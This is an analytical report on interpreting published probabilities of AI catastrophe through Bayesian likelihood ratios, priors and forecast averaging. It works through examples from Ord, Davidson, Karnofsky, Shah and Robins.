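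In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and trained forecasters tried for months to change each other's minds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report that the lowest quarter of the trained forecasters' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 were indistinguishable from zero on the published graph. A ratio can be calculated for forecasters in that group only if they state odds, such as 1 in 20,000.

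Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a track record can show whether someone's small probabilities are too high. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes forecasters according to how little probability they gave to what happened, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to identify the better one with 95% confidence. This assumes that the two forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, or about a thousand if every question had a true probability below 1% (own arithmetic). Refusing to go below 1% is therefore easier to detect than they suggest, though few forecasters have answered a thousand questions of that kind. Until someone checks, a forecaster who says 1% might believe the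 probability is 1% or one in a million. Starting from a prior of one in a million, the implied ratio is 10,000 in the first case and 1 in the second.

### Averaging several candidate priors

A person who can't choose between two priors can give each a weight and combine them. Suppose someone gives 80% weight to the reasoning behind MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100 million, and 20% to another way of thinking that puts the hinge claim at 1 in 100. The combined prior is:

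0.8 × 0.00000001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.2%

Reaching 10% from there takes a ratio of about 55, compared with 11 million from MacAskill's prior alone.

A 20% chance that the second view is right, multiplied by the 1% prior under that view, makes the claim at least 0.2% likely, however small the prior under the first view is. If the first prior were 1 in a million trillion instead of 1 in 100 million, the combined prior would still be 0.2%. Averaging the exponents of the two priors, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻², gives 10⁻⁶·⁸, or 1 in 6.3 million, which is well below that minimum. Reaching 10% from there would take a likelihood ratio of 700,000.

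Davidson's weights show the problem with averaging exponents even more clearly. He gives 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and a probability of zero has no finite exponent, so averaging exponents would reduce the overall probability of AGI to zero because of that one candidate. Averaging the probabilities 4%, 8%, 15% and 0% with his initial weights gives 8.1%, very close to his central estimate, although his full calculation also adjusts the weights and considers different starting dates.

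Averaging the implied ratios is also a mistake. The ratio is 11 million for a prior of 1 in 100 million and 11 for a prior of 1 in 100, so the weighted average would be almost 9 million. The person has to average the priors first, then divide once.

In the hinge example, the answer depends mostly on the weight of the more generous view (own arithmetic).

| Weight on a prior of 1 in 100 | Combined prior | Ratio needed to reach 10% |
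|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 500 | 55 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.01% | about 1 in a million | 110,000 |
| none | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |

Giving the generous view even a one-in-a-million chance of being right doubles the prior and halves the ratio. Anyone who uses the figure of 11 million therefore has to be almost certain that random sampling is the right way to set the prior, and MacAskill's paper gives no reason for that much confidence.

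A participant in the discussion under Shlegeris's post raised a closely related objection, asking MacAskill how much of his 0.1% came from worlds where his outside-view argument, based on random sampling, was right. If someone is 80% confident in that argument but still gives the hinge claim a noticeable probability, most of that probability probably comes from the 20% chance that the argument is wrong. The claim would need an average probability of 0.5% in those cases to reach 0.1% overall (own arithmetic). It then hardly matters how far the random-sampling prior should move in response to evidence.

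The objection is sound, but anyone can invent a generous view and give it some weight. Whoever does so has to defend that weight and set it before considering the evidence. If the 1 in 100 is so high because it already allows for how early in history we live, that fact can't also count towards the 55.

Narayanan and Kapoor note that scoring rules reward a forecaster who is unsure between several probabilities for reporting the mean of those probabilities, although the median might better match what people ordinarily mean by a "true belief". In the example above, the median is 1 in 100 million and the mean is 0.2%. Calculating an implied ratio requires the mean, because that is the probability of the claim once the uncertainty between the two views is included.

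### Working backwards to the prior

When the evidence is easier to judge than the prior, a reader can reverse the calculation:

prior odds = posterior odds / likelihood ratio

Good may have been the first to publish a calculation of this kind, in 1950, according to *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021). His example was extrasensory perception, for which believers and sceptics will never agree on a prior. He imagined a person who correctly guesses every digit in a random series. Each correct guess favours an ability that never fails over chance by 10 to 1, because someone without the ability would be right one time in ten.

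People who find it hard to name a prior can ask how they would react to an imagined result, a method Good called the device of imaginary results. Suppose someone claims an ability to guess correctly, and each correct guess is 10 times as likely if the ability is real. People who would think it more likely real than not after 20 correct guesses must have prior odds above 1 in 10²⁰. If they would still think it more likely unreal after three, their prior odds must be below 1 in 1,000. Someone who claims to have no prior for an AI catastrophe could do the same. If an imaginary discovery with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would bring them to 50%, they started at about 0.1%.

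Good stressed that Bayes' rule only requires the three numbers to be consistent, so a person can settle them in any order. Some statisticians still object that working backwards lets a researcher cheat by choosing whatever prior produces the desired conclusion. Held and colleagues guard against this by comparing the recovered prior with what people already know. In the RECOVERY trial, for instance, COVID-19 patients who received corticosteroids had about 41% lower odds of dying. To remain unconvinced, a sceptic would have to believe beforehand that the drugs were unlikely to change those odds by more than about 16%. That much scepticism is equivalent to an earlier trial with 389 deaths among 1,038 patients in each of two groups, which is more deaths than occurred in either group of the real trial. The sceptic may still be right, but has to explain where such strong prior knowledge comes from.

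Held and colleagues use the same method to expose a common misreading of p-values. Many researchers take a p-value of 0.05 to mean that there is a 5% chance of no real effect. That can be true only if they thought before the experiment that the chance of no effect was at most 10% to 28%, depending on how one converts the p-value into a Bayes factor.

The table applies this reversal to three forecasts. Each entry is the lowest prior consistent with the forecast if the evidence is no stronger than the figure on the left (own calculations).

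| Evidence worth at most | Forecast of 10% | Forecast of 50% | Forecast of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6% | 25% | 40% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 0.11% | 1% | 2% |

A reader can use the last column to test Karnofsky's forecast for 2100. Someone who thinks Karnofsky's evidence multiplies the odds by at most 10 can accept his two-thirds only by starting from a prior of at least 16.7%, which is well inside Davidson's range of 5% to 35%. If the limit is 3, the prior must be at least 40%, which is outside that range. The reader doesn't have to choose between Davidson's three estimates, only to decide whether the required prior is believable.

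If the evidence for the hinge claim has a Bayes factor of at most 100, a forecast of 10% requires a prior of at least 0.11%. That is far above 1 in 100 million, but close to the 1 in 1,000 that Karnofsky reached for any given century after allowing for our early position.

Shlegeris reversed MacAskill's reasoning about extinction in a similar way. If every century is equally dangerous, we can start from the possibility of a very long future and conclude that the danger today is negligible. We can also start from the danger today and conclude that humanity is unlikely to last more than a thousand centuries, since Shlegeris thought nuclear weapons alone might contribute 0.1% per century. The assumption of equal danger permits both inferences, so it is better to start from the quantity we know more about. Shlegeris preferred the second because he had more evidence about present dangers than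 about the length of the future.

### When no reference class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that nobody has a usable starting point for forecasting extinction from AI, because there is no suitable reference class, or set of past cases from which to take a base rate. Insurers use accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count. Someone forecasting whether a country will leave the euro has to choose between failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties and forced currency changes. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these indicates whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They call the difference from other forecasts "a matter of degree, not kind", and they don't object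 in principle to giving probabilities to unique events.

Probability estimates for other unprecedented risks can have a better basis. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. They can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones and use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and how people will govern it.

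Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk from AI is impossible to estimate, so they consider the published probabilities guesses and think governments should not restrict AI development on that basis. One reader replied that the uncertainty also applies to the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that such restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but if the risk is impossible to estimate, they have little basis for being confident of that.

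Their objection is a good reason to distrust any single implied ratio for AI extinction, but a reader can calculate the ratio for many priors instead of choosing one. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* recommends that laboratory researchers do the same, repeating an analysis with several reasonable priors to see how much the result changes. The next table does this for the tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, which were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among the trained forecasters. The ratios were calculated for this report, with each median treated as one person's forecast.

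| Prior | Ratio implied by 3% | Ratio implied by 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 31,000 | 3,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 310 | 38 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 3.8 |
| 1% | 3.1 | 0.38 |

Readers can use the row for whichever comparison they think is the best guide, such as animal extinctions or industrial accidents. For small priors, each tenfold cut in the prior requires evidence ten times as strong to reach the same forecast. The direction of the evidence can also change. From a prior of 1%, the AI experts' median implies evidence for extinction, while the trained forecasters' median implies evidence against it.

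The two columns differ by a factor of about 8 in every row. If the two groups started from the same prior, whatever it was, the AI experts must have found the evidence about 8 times as strong. But their priors may have differed. Narayanan and Kapoor note that few participants changed their minds during the tournament, and suspect that forecasts of AI risk mostly reflect the beliefs people bring with them.

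Listing the ratio for many priors answers only the part of the objection about choosing a prior. The reader still has to judge the strength of the evidence, which is difficult because of the same lack of past cases and theory. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the tournament's forecasters did not use quantitative models and mostly speculated about what powerful AI might do. A reader who has a prior of 0.1% and thinks such speculation can justify a ratio of at most 10 to 1 should have a posterior no higher than 1%, which is above the trained forecasters' median and below the AI experts'.

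## When the stated prior leaves something out

Trying several priors, as in the table for the tournament's forecasts, helps only if each prior is about the same claim as the forecast. The calculation won't reveal a mismatch, because a ratio can be calculated from any two probabilities. A published prior can fail to match a forecast in five ways.

| Possible difference | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
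| Event | Would some outcome count towards one figure but not the other? | Find a prior for the event in the forecast |
| Period | Do both figures cover the same dates? | Convert the prior to the forecast's dates |
| Condition | Does only one figure depend on an assumption, such as "given that AGI is built"? | Allow for the probability of the condition, or calculate a ratio for each step |
| Background information | Did the prior already use some of the evidence the forecaster cites? | Drop that evidence from the cited list, or start from an earlier prior |
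| Author | Did the forecaster ever accept this prior? | Treat the ratio as what a person who did accept it would need |

### A different event or period

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent dystopia. He discusses his figures in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He puts the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 a century, and the risk from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. Treating the first figure as a prior for the second gives an implied ratio of about 1,100 (own arithmetic), but most of that comes from switching from natural risks to AI. Ord's figure for natural risk is low because humans have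 survived for about 2,000 centuries. At a risk of 1% a century, their chance of lasting that long would have been about 2 in a billion (own arithmetic). Nobody had built an advanced AI during those centuries, so this record can't provide a prior for AI.

A prior and posterior about the same subject can still cover somewhat different outcomes. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* notes that the survival record is mainly evidence about extinction and much less about the collapse of civilization. Existential catastrophe includes extinction, so its prior must be at least as high as the prior for extinction, and a ratio calculated from the extinction prior is a maximum. It is also unclear whether Ord's 1 in 10 covers only the risk of an AI seizing power, or also people misusing AI and a gradual handover of control to machines, a question raised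 in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

Two forecasts can differ in both the event and the period they cover. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* lists a 2.84% chance of extinction from AI in the 21st century alongside Ord's 10%, which runs to 2120 and covers more than extinction. The odds differ by a factor of 3.8 (own arithmetic), but Ord's longer period and wider definition could account for much of the difference.

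If the risk is the same every year, converting it to another period is easy. A 10% risk over 100 years leaves a 90% chance of survival, so the chance of surviving 80 years is 0.9^0.8, or 91.9%, and the risk is 8.1%. Assuming a constant risk works well for asteroids but badly for AI, because the risk from AI in a given year depends on what people have built by then. Ord thought an AI catastrophe could well happen within a hundred years but was unlikely within the next year. To convert an AI risk, a reader needs a distribution over arrival dates like Davidson's.

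Mixing yearly and century figures causes much larger errors. Ord's estimate of natural risk, 1 in 10,000 a century, is about 1 in a million a year. Comparing that yearly figure with a forecast for a century would make the ratio about 100 times too large.

Two forecasts with the same deadline may also date the event differently. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he dates an existential catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, even if people die later. If an AI took irreversible control in 2095 and the last humans died in 2110, this would count as an existential catastrophe by 2100 but not as extinction by then.

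### A forecast that depends on a condition

Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, but at about 1 in 3 if humanity goes on mostly ignoring the danger. He held both views at once, and the first figure is lower because it allows for the chance that people will respond to the danger. Treating 1 in 3 as his prior and 1 in 6 as his posterior would give a ratio of 0.4, as if he had found evidence that the world was safer.

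To compare a conditional figure with an unconditional one, a reader needs the probability of the condition and the risk if the condition fails:

P(H) = P(condition) × P(H | condition) + P(no condition) × P(H | no condition)

Ord thinks a really serious effort could remove nearly all the risk. If the only possibilities were business as usual, with a 1 in 3 risk, and complete success, with no risk, his overall estimate of 1 in 6 would imply a 50% chance of each (own arithmetic). This simplifies his view, since he probably also thinks partial success is possible.

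Forecasts can depend on conditions that are easy to miss. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 common mistakes, including forecasting when people "could" build AGI instead of when they "will". The first kind of forecast assumes that nobody chooses to slow down. The AI Futures Project has explicitly made this assumption in its forecasts since August 2026. Comparing such a forecast with a prior for when people will build AGI treats the assumption as evidence for an early date.

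The most common condition in forecasts of AI risk is that somebody builds AGI. If only AGI could cause the catastrophe in question, then:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe | AGI)

The evidence about whether AGI will arrive may have little to do with the evidence about whether it would lead to catastrophe, so each probability needs its own ratio. In the next table, three forecasters each start with a 20% chance of AGI and a 5% chance of catastrophe given AGI, which gives a 1% chance of catastrophe. All figures are invented.

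| Forecaster | New P(AGI) | New P(catastrophe given AGI) | New P(catastrophe) | Ratio for AGI | Ratio for catastrophe given AGI | Overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 8% | 16 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| B | 20% | 40% | 8% | 1 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| C | 80% | 1.25% | 1% | 16 | 0.24 | 1 |

A and B have the same prior, posterior and overall ratio for catastrophe, but they need quite different evidence. A has to explain why AGI is now so likely. B has learned nothing about whether AGI will arrive and has to explain why it would be so dangerous. C found strong evidence that AGI is coming and fairly strong evidence that it would be safe, but these offset each other, so C's overall ratio is 1, as if C had found no evidence at all.

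The two separate ratios don't multiply to the overall one. A's 16 and 2.1 make 34, far more than 8.6. The probabilities do multiply, since A made AGI 4 times as probable, catastrophe given AGI twice as probable, and catastrophe 8 times as probable. The ratio of 16 compares worlds with AGI to worlds without it, whereas 2.1 compares two kinds of world that both have AGI:

ratio for catastrophe given AGI = P(E | AGI and catastrophe) / P(E | AGI and no catastrophe)

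Suppose an AI system does unexpectedly well in a difficult mathematics exam. That result may be much more likely if AGI is coming than if it isn't, but about equally likely whether AGI would be safe or dangerous. Then the result belongs only in the first ratio, and it can't raise the chance of catastrophe above 5%, because even a forecaster who was certain of AGI would give catastrophe only a 5% chance. Anyone who starts where A did and ends above 5% must therefore have other evidence about how dangerous AGI would be.

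A reader who mixes up conditional and unconditional figures gets a ratio that doesn't measure anyone's evidence. Pairing the original 1% for catastrophe with A's new 10% for catastrophe given AGI gives 11. Pairing the original 5% for catastrophe given AGI with A's new 8% for catastrophe gives 1.7.

Ord's 10% for AI is a product of this kind. He explained it as a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, times a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Davidson's 20% for AGI by 2100 can serve as a rough prior for the first factor, which gives an odds ratio of 4. The real ratio is probably somewhat higher, because an AI more intelligent than humanity is harder to build than one that matches a human.

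Ord gave no prior for the second factor. He argued that people control the planet because they think and cooperate better than other animals, so they would lose that advantage to a more intelligent AI. A reader who put the danger at 1% before hearing this argument would need a ratio of 25 to reach 20%, while one who started at 5% would need 4.8 (own arithmetic). If the argument supports a ratio of at most 10, like the informal argument in the earlier example, it could justify Ord's 20% for the second reader but not for the first. Dividing by the natural risk gave a ratio of 1,100, which obscured this dependence on the reader's prior.

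### Evidence that the prior already includes

The prior Davidson developed for Open Philanthropy already includes growth in AI research and computing power. Karnofsky's ratios of 6.7 and 8 therefore measure only the effect of other considerations, so they are not comparable to a list of evidence that includes this growth.

The three versions of Davidson's model show roughly how much this matters. The table gives the ratio each version would imply for a hypothetical forecast of a 30% chance of AGI by 2036.

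| How Davidson defines a trial | His prior for 2036 | Ratio needed to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 4% | 10.3 |
| A 1% increase in total research | 8% | 4.9 |
| A 1% increase in computing power | 15% | 2.4 |

Counting trials by computing power instead of by years raises the forecast from 4% to 15%, which multiplies the odds by about 4.2. The 15% therefore already accounts for rapid growth in computing power. A reader who starts from 15% and applies the same factor again counts that growth twice and gets 43% (own arithmetic). The factor is approximate because Davidson also had to choose the chance of success in the first trial separately for each version.

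A reader can remove growth in computing power from the cited evidence, or keep it there and start from the calendar-year version of the prior. Either works as long as the growth is counted only once. Lewis criticized MacAskill for the opposite problem, a prior that left out facts both sides already knew.

Some facts belong partly in the prior and partly in the evidence. Davidson had to forecast how fast computing power would grow after 2020, so his prior already includes growth at the rate he forecast, but faster growth is new evidence. The best correction is to rerun his model with the actual figures.

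Benchmark results are harder to separate from Davidson's prior, because some of the improvement comes from computing power he already counted. A reader should therefore estimate how probable each result was given that computing power. If a result had a 60% chance when AGI is near and a 20% chance otherwise, it seems to favor near AGI by 3 to 1. But if people who already knew about the extra computing power would have put those chances at 80% and 50%, the result multiplies the odds in Davidson's prior by only 1.6. These figures are this report's own.

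Evidence can also enter a prior without its author noticing. Davidson chose his first-year chance of 1 in 300 when he already knew that decades of research had not produced AGI. He then lowered the estimate to account for those same decades. He has acknowledged that this knowledge may have influenced his choice of range, which would make his prior too low and the ratios calculated from it too high.

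Davidson also says that he sometimes judged his inputs by whether the final probabilities looked reasonable. This is a sensible way to catch absurd inputs, such as the 50% first-year chance under Laplace's rule. But a person's sense of what is reasonable may already reflect what AI systems can do. If so, the prior includes some of that evidence, even though it won't appear in any list of the model's inputs.

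### A prior from another author

Karnofsky's ratios combine his forecasts with Davidson's prior. The ratio of 8 for 2100 is therefore the strength of evidence Karnofsky would need to reach his forecast if he started from Davidson's 20%. He may have started from a different prior, so the ratio doesn't show how strong he considered his evidence. It is still useful to readers who accept Davidson's prior and are deciding whether to accept Karnofsky's forecast.

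The problem is worse if the prior's author had a different purpose. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026), uses a model to study what happens when people estimate the probabilities of many threats and rank them. The threats at the top tend to be ones whose probability they overestimated, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The model gives each of 100 imaginary threats a true probability of at least 1 in 10 million, with higher probabilities proportionally rarer. It then multiplies or divides each probability by a random factor, which is at most 100 about two-thirds of the time. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate for the top-ranked threat was a factor of about 60,000.

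titotal compares one of these simulated rankings with Ord's list, so a reader might be tempted to use the distribution of true probabilities as a prior for Ord's 10%. A threat drawn at random from that distribution has an average probability of about 1 in 600,000, so the implied ratio is about 67,000 (own arithmetic). But Ord never started from there. titotal chose the minimum of 1 in 10 million arbitrarily, because it barely affects how much people overestimate the top threat. Raising it to 1 in a million would leave that result almost unchanged but cut the implied ratio to about 7,500.

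The figures of 67,000 and 7,500 are how strong the evidence would have to be for a reader to agree with Ord if they believed that AI was a random draw from titotal's distribution. Few people would believe that, because they know things about AI that distinguish it from a random threat. titotal also describes the distribution as a flawed approximation. We therefore can't conclude from either figure that Ord overestimated his evidence.

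Even so, the model gives a reason to worry about Ord's figure. If estimates of existential risk are often wrong by a factor of 100, people should trust the highest one less because it is the highest. They would need a better estimate of the typical error to know how much less.

### Priors named afterwards

Many people form a view about AI risk over years and name a prior only when they want to explain it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, did this in the discussion under Buck Shlegeris's post *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020). Shlegeris had described two groups of people who work on existential risk. One group tends to put the risk from AI at 1% to 10% and is reassured that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Shlegeris leaned toward the other group, which tends to put the risk at 40% to 80% and sees the many nuclear near misses as evidence that people can't handle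 dangerous technology.

Shah began with the claim that an accident with some powerful technology will directly cause human extinction. With no other information, he said, he would give it a probability of perhaps 0.1%. The claim names a particular technology, and the probabilities for all technologies can't add up to more than 100% because humanity can go extinct only once. People also tend to try to avoid extinction. Arguments about AI and about how badly humanity might respond then brought him to about 10%. He measured this change in powers of ten and compared it with the change that higher forecasts would need. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

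| Forecast | Shah's figure for the change in odds | Implied ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2 | 111 | 6.8 |
| 50% | +3 | 999 | 10.0 |
| 90% | +4 | about 9,000 | 13.1 |

Shah added that he had not reached his view by choosing a prior and multiplying it by likelihoods. He wanted to show that both groups agreed on a large update towards danger, and that the pessimists needed a larger one. When people answered him with a single example of something going wrong, he was tempted to ask where they thought his 10% came from.

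Because Shah chose the 0.1% prior afterwards, the ratio of 111 can't show that he gave the evidence too much or too little weight. If he had chosen a prior of 1%, the ratio for the same 10% posterior would have been only 11. But anyone who finds 0.1% a fair starting point must either accept that the evidence is worth about 111 to 1 or reject the 10%.

Comparing the forecasts is more reliable, because a shared prior cancels out, as it did for the tournament's two groups. Someone who started from the same prior as Shah and ended at 50% must have found the evidence 9 times as strong as he did, and someone who ended at 90% must have found it 81 times as strong.

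The checklist also applies to Shah's prior, which covers accidents that directly cause extinction, while the two groups forecast existential risk from AI, a wider category. Shah thought 0.1% was high for an average technology but allowed that AI might be unusually powerful even among powerful technologies, so the prior already includes part of the case for worrying about AI. Someone who gives the average technology 0.01% would need a ratio of about 1,100 to reach 10%, and that ratio would include whatever AI's power contributes (own arithmetic).

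In another comment, Shah guessed that he would perhaps be at 30% if he accepted a model in which coordination is hard and humanity has avoided disaster only by luck. Moving from 10% to 30% takes a likelihood ratio of 3.9 (own arithmetic). Even if he completely accepted that view of history, he would need a further factor of 2.3 to reach 50%, or 9.3 to reach 80%. Shah made the guess casually, but it suggests that the two groups also disagree about something other than the nuclear record, such as how hard it is to make AI safe.

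People who state their probabilities after the event also tend to choose numbers that favour their own views. Shlegeris wrote that in 1945 he might have put a 30% chance on nobody using a nuclear weapon in the following decades. He also thought he would have given various reckless acts a 30% chance, while his opponents would have given them only about 5%. On those figures, each act favours his view by 6 to 1. But he chose both numbers after he knew what had happened, and he chose the 5% on his opponents' behalf.

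In the post's imagined conversation, the opponent answers that writers of the time, such as Bertrand Russell, seemed to think the peaceful outcome was very unlikely, and Shlegeris accepts the point. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the optimists would have given that outcome a 90% chance. The outcome then favours the optimists' view by 3 to 1 if the pessimists would have given it 30%, but by 30 to 1 if they would have given it only 3%. A commenter added that the pessimists would also have lost bets on arms-control treaties, on international inspections and on South Africa giving up its nuclear weapons. What people wrote in 1945 would be a better source for the missing priors than either side's memory of what it would have believed.

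## When the final forecast is an average and not an update

Many published AI forecasts are weighted averages. The forecaster gets one number from a model or from their own reasoning, gets another from a survey or from people they respect, and settles somewhere in between. This is called linear pooling:

pooled forecast = weight × other forecast + (1 − weight) × own forecast

The averaging formula contains no likelihoods, so the ratio of the final odds to the starting odds may depend more on the weight and the starting forecast than on any evidence.

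Forecasters also blend models with surveys by using survey answers as a model's inputs. Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines estimates when enough computing power will be available to train transformative AI. Her own median was 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the same model gives a median of about 2090 with inputs from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting. The later date comes from replacing her inputs with theirs, not from updating a 2050 forecast on new evidence.

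### Three factors that weren't likelihood ratios

Liam Robins, a mathematics student who writes about AI policy, has published both kinds of forecast for "P(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), he went through 11 claims that would each be a reason not to expect doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon". His probabilities for these claims gave a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040. He then multiplied this by three numbers he called Bayes factors, whose product is 0.09, and got 2.76%.

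Within two weeks he had read new research by the AI company Anthropic on misaligned AI systems. He raised the first figure to about 37.5% and changed the title to *My P(doom) is 3.38%*. He kept the same three factors, and the table shows what happened to them afterwards.

| Reason to expect no doom | June 2025 | After a debate | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past predictions of doom were wrong | 0.75 | 0.8 | dropped |
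| Superforecasters think the risk is low | 0.2 | 0.4 | replaced by a 60% weight |
| AI developers and officials seem unworried | 0.6 | 0.7 | dropped |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.224 | none |
| Final forecast | 3.38% | 8% | 17.42% |

The factors multiply to 0.09, which as a Bayes factor is evidence of about 11 to 1 against doom. But going from 37.5% to 3.38% implies evidence of 17 to 1 against (own arithmetic). The figures differ because Robins multiplied his probability by the factors, when a Bayes factor should multiply the odds. Multiplying his odds by 0.09 would have given a probability of 5.1%.

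This mistake turned his update into an average. Multiplying a probability by 0.2 is the same as averaging it with a forecast of zero weighted at 80%. Together, the three factors gave the forecast of zero a weight of 91%, so Robins could never have ended above 9%, as a commenter on his post noticed. Someone who began 99% sure of doom would have ended at 8.9%, but at 90% if the same factors had multiplied the odds instead (own arithmetic).

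The debate in the table was with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk and puts the chance of doom at about 50%. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira explained to Robins that likelihood ratios multiply odds, and then questioned the first factor. People before 2027 will have seen no human extinction whether humanity is going to die out that year or survive, so the observation can't be evidence for either outcome. Robins agreed that he had been wrong to call the first factor a Bayes factor, but he kept it and weakened it to 0.8.

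His new factors gave 8%, though they would have given 12% if he had multiplied the odds. Going from 3% to 8% is like going from 50% to about 74% (own arithmetic), not to more than 90% as Shapira suggested.

The commenter also suspected that Robins would have chosen different factors if his first figure had been different. Robins had put the risk between 1% and 5% before he wrote the post, and he told Shapira that his intuition was still 3%. He thought this intuition had been based on the three considerations all along. But if the commenter is right, the 17 to 1 ratio measures only the gap between the result of the 11 claims and a number Robins already believed.

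### A weight of 60%

A year later, Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gave up the three factors. His own reasoning now gave 42.22%. In a recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster had given a 0.88% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. He gave that figure a weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

By my calculation, the implied ratio is 3.5 to 1 against doom. The two forecasts are about slightly different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, so an AI that took permanent control but killed few people would not count.

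Comparing the two years' final forecasts is even more misleading. The rise from 3.38% to 17.42% implies a ratio of 6 in favour of doom, but the estimate from Robins's own reasoning rose only from 37.5% to 42.22%, a ratio of 1.2. If he had given the same 0.88% a 60% weight in 2025, his forecast that year would have been 15.5% (own arithmetic). He attributes most of the increase to the change of method.

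The next table applies Robins's 2026 rule to people with different initial forecasts. The last column shows where they would end up if they had instead found evidence worth 3.5 to 1 against doom. All figures except Robins's own were calculated for this report.

| Own forecast | After the 60% weight | Implied ratio | After evidence of 3.5 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.57% | 5.7 for | 0.03% |
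| 5% | 2.5% | 2 against | 1.5% |
| 42.22% (Robins) | 17.4% | 3.5 against | 17.4% |
| 90% | 36.5% | 16 against | 72% |
| 99% | 40.1% | 148 against | 97% |

These people use the same rule and the same outside opinion, but the implied "evidence" ranges from 5.7:1 for doom to 148:1 against it, only because their priors differ.

A reader who isn't sure whether a forecaster updated or averaged can ask where they would have ended if they had started at 90%. If Robins had treated the survey as evidence worth 3.5 to 1, he would answer 72%. Under his actual rule the answer is 37%. For an average, the number worth recovering is the weight:

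weight = (own forecast − final forecast) / (own forecast − other forecast)

For Robins this weight is 24.8/41.34, or 60%. The reader can consider whether superforecasters deserve that much weight on this question. Robins calls the 60% "largely arbitrary", and a weight of 80% would have given a final forecast of 9.1%. The exact number in the survey barely affects the result. Robins would still have ended at 16.9% if the median superforecaster had put the risk at one in a billion (own arithmetic).

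He also says he could have adjusted his forecast logarithmically. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same 60% weight gives 4.9%, and the implied ratio becomes 14 to 1 against (own arithmetic). The choice of averaging method therefore changes the apparent strength of the evidence by a factor of 4.

### Averaging again after new evidence

Linear pooling can be coherent. If Robins thinks there is a 60% chance that the superforecasters' view of AI is right and a 40% chance that his own is, his overall probability is the weighted average of the two forecasts, just as it is for someone averaging several candidate priors. But new evidence should then change the weights as well as the forecasts.

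Suppose researchers discover something that Robins and the superforecasters all consider 10 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. His own forecast rises from 42% to 88%, and theirs rises from 0.88% to 8.2%. If he averages the two, again giving theirs 60% of the weight, his final forecast rises from 17.4% to 40%. That change implies a ratio of only 3.2, although he and the superforecasters all put it at 10.

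He can get the correct answer, 68%, by multiplying the odds of his pooled forecast by 10. Averaging the updated forecasts also gives 68% if he first corrects the weights. The discovery was more likely on his view than on the superforecasters', so the chance that his view is right rises from 40% to 75%. Averaging log odds with fixed weights doesn't require this correction, because the result is the same whether he averages before or after the discovery (own figures and arithmetic).

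### When another person's forecast is evidence

Robins stopped using a Bayes factor for the superforecasters because he thought Bayes' theorem alone could not settle how much to trust them. He was right that something was missing, but a likelihood ratio for their opinion does exist:

P(they say 0.88% | catastrophe) / P(they say 0.88% | no catastrophe)

Estimating how strongly their opinion counts as evidence requires knowing how often they give such low numbers before events that do happen. Suppose they put the risk below 1% nine times out of ten when no catastrophe is coming. If they would also do so half the time when one is coming, their opinion is evidence against a catastrophe by a ratio of 1.8 to 1, which lowers Robins's forecast from 42% to 29%. If they would do so only one time in ten, the ratio is 9 to 1 and his forecast falls to 7.5% (own figures).

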